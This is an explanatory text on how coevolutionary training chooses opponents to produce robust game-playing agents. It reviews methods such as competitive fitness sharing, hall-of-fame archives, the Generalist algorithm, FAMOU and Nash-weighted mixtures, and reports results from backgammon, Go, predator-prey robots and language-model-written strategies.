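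Even in backgammon, progress faltered at first. The altered copy initially had to win three of four games, which an equally good player would do by luck 31% of the time if the games were independent. Blair and Pollack thought the resulting drift was making the network worse, so they later required five wins out of six and then seven out of eight. These stricter rules reduced an equally good copy's chance of passing by luck to 11% and then 3.5%.

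In 2004, Cartlidge knew of no technique designed to prevent mediocre stable states, but found that reduced virulence could help when combined with methods that preserve diversity. He also described the informal truces of the First World War, when soldiers in opposing trenches avoided killing one another. Officers ended these truces by rotating troops and ordering raids. In coevolution, the equivalent of rotating troops is bringing in opponents from outside the run.

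Detecting the problem also requires outside opponents. A high score against a fixed opponent can hide weakness, and so can an even score in coevolution, because two weak populations may look as well matched as two strong ones. A backgammon network that plays only against slightly altered copies of itself will win about half its games whether it is a beginner or an expert. Blair and Pollack could tell the difference because they also tested their networks against PUBEVAL, which the earliest networks never beat.

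## Which ways of choosing opponents produce the most robust agents?

Testing against an outside opponent such as PUBEVAL can show that a population has stalled, but training against better-chosen opponents might have prevented it. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew described three methods for choosing and weighting opponents: competitive fitness sharing, shared sampling and the hall of fame.

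### Rosin and Belew's methods

Competitive fitness sharing gives more credit for beating an opponent that few others can beat, like the resource sharing that Cartlidge describes. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, give the fitness of agent $i$ as

$$f_i = \sum_{j \in X_i} \frac{1}{N_j},$$

where $X_i$ is the set of opponents that the agent defeated and $N_j$ is the number of times opponent $j$ lost. In the invented example below, four predators each chase the same four prey, and a tick means a capture.

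| Predator | Slow runner | Fast runner | Hider | Dodger | Wins | Shared fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 3 | 1.17 |
| Sprinter B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 3 | 1.17 |
| Searcher | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 2 | 0.67 |
| Ambusher | – | – | – | ✓ | 1 | 1.00 |

Three predators caught the slow runner and three caught the hider, so each of those captures is worth 1/3. Catching the fast runner is worth 1/2, and catching the dodger is worth 1. If the best three predators reproduce, ranking them by number of wins eliminates the Ambusher, the only predator that can catch dodgers. Fitness sharing instead eliminates the Searcher, which catches only prey that the Sprinters can also catch.

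Fitness sharing can't cure complete disengagement, because when no predator catches any prey, there are no points to share. Cartlidge and Bullock compared resource sharing with reduced virulence in a simple matching game and found that the two had significantly different effects.

Shared sampling chooses the agents that the other side will face. It starts with the agent that won most often in the previous generation, then adds one that did well where the first did badly, and continues until the sample is large enough. From the four predators above, a sample of two would contain a Sprinter and the Ambusher, which together catch all four prey. A random pair would catch all four only a third of the time.

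The hall of fame adds past champions to these current opponents. It stores the agent with the most wins in each generation, not the one with the highest shared fitness, because that score might come from a single rare win. Rosin also tried shared sampling on the archive, but a random draw worked as well.

Lubberts and Miikkulainen tested the three methods by evolving neural networks to play Go on a small board. They evolved one population to play well in general and another to exploit the first one's weaknesses. To keep the games close, they gave the weaker side extra points, one at a time. They also evolved a comparison group against gnugo, a rule-based Go program.

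The comparison group took 18 generations to beat gnugo and then stopped improving, which looks like saturation. In a typical coevolutionary run, the networks beat gnugo after five generations without having trained against it. By the seventh generation, they could beat every network in the comparison group. These results are measured in generations rather than games, so extra evaluation may explain some of the difference. Gnugo was also a weak standard, because its developers had apparently not designed it for such small boards.

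With all three methods, the networks took an average of seven generations to beat gnugo. They took 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without fitness sharing. These figures measure how fast the networks reached a modest level, not how robust they eventually became. The hall of fame also had little chance to help, because a run of a dozen generations produces few old champions to forget.

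### Four algorithms for predator and prey robots

Much longer runs are a better test of memory. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca ran four algorithms ten times each, with 75 billion evaluation steps per run. The predator and prey were simulated robots, 17 cm across, in a walled arena 3 m square. An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the scores depended on when the predator caught the prey. For example, a capture after 250 steps gave the prey 0.25 and the predator 0.75.

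The prey's wheels could turn at up to 10 radians per second and the predator's at up to 8.5, which made the prey about 18% faster. Nolfi and Pagliuca chose these limits so that neither side would reach the highest or lowest possible score. In the 1998 experiments, the prey were twice as fast as the predators.

The four algorithms used the same method to improve a controller but chose opponents differently.

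**Archive** is the hall-of-fame algorithm described earlier, with one lineage on each side and ten opponents drawn at random from the other side's past champions. The budget allows about 94,000 generations if every episode runs to its full length, and more if captures end some episodes early. On average, half of each draw comes from the first half of the run so far, so a robot late in the run may spend much of its training on opponents it can already beat.

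**Maxsolve\*** is meant to reduce that waste by limiting the archive to 25,000 robots. It divides the run into ten phases and records how well each archived robot does against opponents from each phase. A robot can be deleted if another does at least as well against the opponents from every phase. Once the archive is full, the algorithm deletes one such robot at random in each generation.

**Archive\*** keeps every champion from ten separate lineages on each side in a shared archive, so a predator meets prey from ten lineages instead of one. Because the total budget is the same, each lineage evolves for only about a tenth as many generations.

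**Generalist** has no archive. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, and each side repeats the following steps:

1. Play all 80 agents against all 80 opponents.
2. Copy ten agents chosen at random, and choose ten training opponents.
3. Evolve the copies for 20 generations against those ten opponents only.
4. Test the evolved copies against all 80 opponents, including the 70 that they didn't train against.
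5. Replace the worst agents in the population with the best copies, but only where a copy has a higher average against all 80.

The pseudocode for step 2 picks the ten opponents that do best against the selected agents, but the accompanying text describes a selection meant to maximise diversity.

Nolfi and Pagliuca took one champion predator and one champion prey from each run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey. The table gives the average scores.

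| Algorithm | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Every predator met the same 40 prey, all but one of them from other runs, so this is a form of cross-test. The Generalist robots did significantly better than the rest, both as predators and as prey. Archive\* also did significantly better than Archive, even though each of its lineages evolved for far fewer generations. This suggests that more varied opponents made up for the shorter evolution. Maxsolve\* and Archive did not differ significantly.

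A master tournament supported the same conclusion. All four algorithms made progress overall, but only the Generalist robots improved in every phase of the run. Robots from the other three sometimes got worse before improving again.

The best robots could drive both forwards and backwards and switch direction as the chase required. This ability was more common among the Generalist robots. Top speed was capped, so robots could not gain an advantage by driving faster, but they could by reversing without first turning around.

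### Why discarding narrow improvements helps

Suppose that a copy in the Generalist algorithm raises its average score against the ten training opponents from 0.50 to 0.70, while its average against the other 70 falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Judged on training contests alone, this is a large improvement. Against all 80, however, its average is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.70 + 70 \times 0.45}{80} \approx 0.48.$$

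If every agent in the population averages 0.50, the copy replaces none of them. A gain of 0.20 against the training opponents is worth keeping only if the average score against the other 70 falls by less than about 0.03.

The check takes fairly little computation. If each pair plays once, steps 1 and 4 take 7,200 contests, compared with 80,000 for the training in step 3. The check also exposes losses that the current training opponents would miss, as random opponents did in Othello.

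An earlier experiment in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, where Simione and Nolfi introduced the algorithm, gives more direct evidence. Their version divided the 80 opponents into ten groups according to which agents did well against them, and used the strongest opponent from each group. Each of the five runs lasted 150,000 generations. Predators from the final generation scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, but only about 0.25 against prey from their own generation, so the prey had become much harder to catch.

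In a control version, all 80 agents trained against all 80 opponents, so no opponents were left for a separate check. This version produced no significant historical progress and no consistent global progress. A shortage of contests can't explain the failure, because the control used 6,400 pairings per generation and the Generalist algorithm used only 100.

But the control changed more than the check. In the Generalist version, at most ten of the 80 agents could be new after each training phase, so old strategies stayed in the population for longer. The population may have worked partly as an archive, and some of the benefit may have come from slower change. The 2025 comparison has a similar problem, because the Generalist algorithm kept 80 agents per side while the others had one or ten lineages.

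Results against the 70 checking opponents decide which agents survive, so those opponents aren't truly held out either. The champions from other runs are a stricter test because they had no influence on which agents survived.

Even the best algorithm, Generalist, produced agents with weaknesses. Two of its predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey champions from the other three algorithms. Another was also generally effective but was helpless against one prey. The prey moved back and forth, and the predator responded by spinning on the spot. The two came from separate runs, so neither had trained against the other.

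Many pairings were also very one-sided, as the standard deviation of the predators' scores was about 0.4 for every algorithm on a scale from 0 to 1. Nolfi and Pagliuca did not freeze the champions and train new opponents against them, so their results show better average performance but not how badly the champions could do in the worst case.

### Adding champions to a fixed set

A designer who already has some good opponents can keep them and also use coevolution. Li and colleagues started with a fixed set of opponents and added evolved champions to it. Their system, FAMOU, evolves strategies for a maritime game of capture the flag between teams of three agents. A team scores by carrying the enemy's flag to a corner on its own side, and can tag opponents that enter its territory.

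Each strategy is a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines. A language model receives a program and its results against each opponent, then writes a new version. The search starts from four handwritten strategies and lasts 400 iterations. Some evolved programs contain methods that the originals lacked, such as simulating 23 possible headings 1.5 seconds ahead before choosing one.

FAMOU changes how it evaluates programs in three ways:

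- **New opponents.** Each new champion joins the opponent pool with a high weight. *Digital Red Queen* also trained new programs against past champions, but FAMOU keeps its original opponents in the pool as well.
- **Extra weight on the hardest opponent.** The system finds the opponent against which the champion wins least often, doubles that opponent's weight and reduces the others in proportion.
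- **Careful evaluation.** Programs normally play three games against each opponent, but promising ones play 20 before the system makes a final choice.

With five equally weighted opponents, doubling the weight of the hardest one raises it from 20% to 40% and lowers each of the others to 15%. Doubling it again would raise it to 80%, which is close to training against a single opponent. This method therefore needs a limit on how much weight one opponent can have, or it may encourage the overfitting it is meant to prevent.

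The longer evaluation addresses serious noise in the scores. In preliminary tests, scores from three games had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, two other systems that use language models to evolve code, both with fixed opponents. They ran each system three times with each of two language models. The final programs played 20 games against each of five training opponents and five held-out ones.

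| Language model | System | Wins against training opponents | Wins against held-out opponents | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | FAMOU | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | ShinkaEvolve | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 |
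| Gemini-2.5-Flash | OpenEvolve | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve, the fixed-opponent system, did slightly better than FAMOU against the training opponents but scored 27.5 points lower against held-out ones. That gap is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points for these two systems. An experimenter who looked only at results against the training opponents would have picked the less robust system.

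With Gemini, FAMOU still won most often against held-out opponents, but its results dropped more than those of the other two systems because it had done so much better against the training opponents. A small drop is therefore not a good goal in itself, and even a program that loses to everyone has no drop.

The comparison gave every system the same number of iterations, but FAMOU used more computation because its evaluations were longer and its set of opponents kept growing. The three systems also choose parents and maintain variety in different ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of evolving opponents.

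In tests using Gemini, Li and colleagues removed FAMOU's mechanisms one at a time to separate their effects. They combined win rate and winning margin into a single score, weighting win rate at 70%.

| Version of FAMOU | Combined score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.521 | – |
| No champions added to the opponents | 0.450 | −0.071 |
| No extra weight on the hardest opponent | 0.424 | −0.097 |
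| No careful evaluation | 0.385 | −0.136 |
| None of the three mechanisms | 0.432 | −0.089 |

Removing careful evaluation did more damage than removing coevolution, and more than removing all three mechanisms together, possibly because adding champions helps only if they are good. When the system judges programs on three games, it may add lucky but mediocre programs to the pool and put extra weight on the wrong opponent.

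However, each row comes from a single run. In the main experiment, the three complete Gemini runs had a standard deviation of 0.108, larger than the loss from removing coevolution. Li and colleagues found a statistically significant difference for careful evaluation (p = 0.002) but not for coevolution (p = 0.084). These tests compared results across ten opponents, so they apply only to the programs those runs produced and don't account for variation between runs.

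A FAMOU strategy also entered the 2026 competition for this game and came first in the round-robin on real hardware and third in simulation. This is useful evidence that it could beat other teams' programs. But Li and colleagues don't report entering a version evolved without coevolution, so the results don't show how much the evolving opponents contributed.

### Training opponents chosen by people

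The Tron experiment used outside opponents for training as well as testing. In Tron, each player leaves a wall behind it as it moves and loses if it crashes. Visitors to a website played against evolved agents, and the results of their games helped determine which agents survived.

Games with people were scarce, so the system needed promising candidates to play them. In *Novelty Engine*, Funes describes a separate population of 1,000 agents that produced these candidates by playing against a training set of 25. An agent scored more for beating a trainer that seldom lost, and the better half of the population survived each generation. At first, 15 of the trainers were the agents with the best records against people. The other ten were replaced every generation, using a rule adapted from Rosin's work. The rule favoured agents that could beat opponents that the trainers already chosen could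 not beat.

Funes explains in *Feedback from Main Population to Novelty Engine* that he hoped practice against the 15 fixed trainers, which had done well against people, would produce more such agents. A control experiment that tested agents against 90 survivors of the games with people suggested that it didn't. Agents peaked at about 65% when all 25 trainers changed every generation, but levelled off near 50% when 15 were fixed. Increasing the changing set from 25 to 100 trainers sped up learning per generation but didn't raise the final result.

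The 90 test agents had evolved under the arrangement with 15 fixed trainers, so we would expect that arrangement to score near 50%. Agents trained against a fully changing set did consistently better than the test agents.

Funes reports in *Tuning up the Novelty Engine* that, after the control experiment, the system kept only the best agent of all time as a fixed trainer. The training arrangement changed twice during the project. New agents became slightly stronger after the first change and much stronger after the second. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other developments in the system may have contributed.

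Results against other agents were a poor guide to results against people. Every agent on the website was among the best from a long coevolutionary run, yet Funes found that their strength against people ranged from very bad to very good. Funes also reports that, over the experiment, the system went from ranking below 70% of human players to ranking in the top 5%. Human results thus seem to have been more useful for deciding which agents to keep than for supplying a large permanent set of trainers.

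### Weighting opponents with a Nash equilibrium

Drawing opponents evenly from an archive gives common strategies more influence, as with the ten slow chasers. One remedy is to weight opponents by the archive's Nash equilibrium. If an archive for rock-paper-scissors holds ten copies of rock, one of paper and one of scissors, each move still has a total weight of one third, so no strategy can gain by exploiting the surplus of rock.

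Policy-space response oracles, a general method for training agents in games, can use this kind of weighting. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, describe it in four steps:

1. Each side keeps a growing collection of strategies.
2. Every strategy plays every strategy on the other side, which gives a table of results.
3. From the table, the algorithm calculates how one side should mix its strategies.
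4. The other side trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mixture, adds it to its collection, and the process repeats.

COvolve applies this to agents and their environments, including mazes and simulated city traffic. A language model writes programs to control an agent and also writes new environments in which those programs should do badly. If $m_{ij}$ is the success rate of program $i$ in environment $j$, COvolve chooses the probabilities $p_i$ with the best worst case:

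$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i m_{ij}.$$

Suppose one program solves maze A 90% of the time and maze B 20% of the time, while another solves maze A 30% of the time and maze B 80% of the time. Judged by its worst result, the second program is better, with 30% against 20%. Choosing the first program with probability 5/12 and the second with probability 7/12 gives a 55% success rate in both mazes. However, that rate is an average over many attempts, and on any one attempt the agent may still draw the program that is bad at the maze it faces.

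Sygkounas and colleagues check whether each environment can be solved, because an adversary may produce impossible ones. They report that calculating the mixture of strategies is essential to prevent forgetting, and that keeping only the latest best program doesn't prevent it. That comparison supports keeping and weighting old strategies, but it doesn't test whether evolving environments are better than a good fixed set.

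League training, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, also keeps old agents but relies more on practical rules to choose opponents. Its main agents play more often against opponents that beat them, much as FAMOU puts extra weight on its hardest opponent. The league also includes "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in others. They resemble the adversaries in KataGo's arms race, which shows why training against such opponents can't guarantee safety from a new attack.

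Language models have made it easier to test different ways of keeping old strategies, because they can write complete agents instead of adjusting thousands of connection weights. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, used GPT-4o to write programs for Car Tag, a chase in which the pursuer is faster but the evader can turn more sharply. They compared four methods:

- Keep one program per side and rewrite it using the result of each contest.
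- Keep an archive of different programs, whether or not they are good.
- Keep an archive of different programs, but replace a program when a similar one does better.
- Rewrite one program per side without showing the model any results.

All four methods started with the same simple pursuer and evader and produced 250 programs per side. Only the third method produced both pursuers and evaders that did well in a tournament between the champions, but the differences were not statistically significant.

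The fourth method also produced a strong pursuer but had trouble with evaders. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the language model already knew many good control methods from its training data. If so, some of the champions' skill came from that knowledge and not from the contests. None of the four methods trained against a fixed opponent, so the Car Tag results can't show whether evolving opponents made the agents more robust than a well-chosen fixed set would have.
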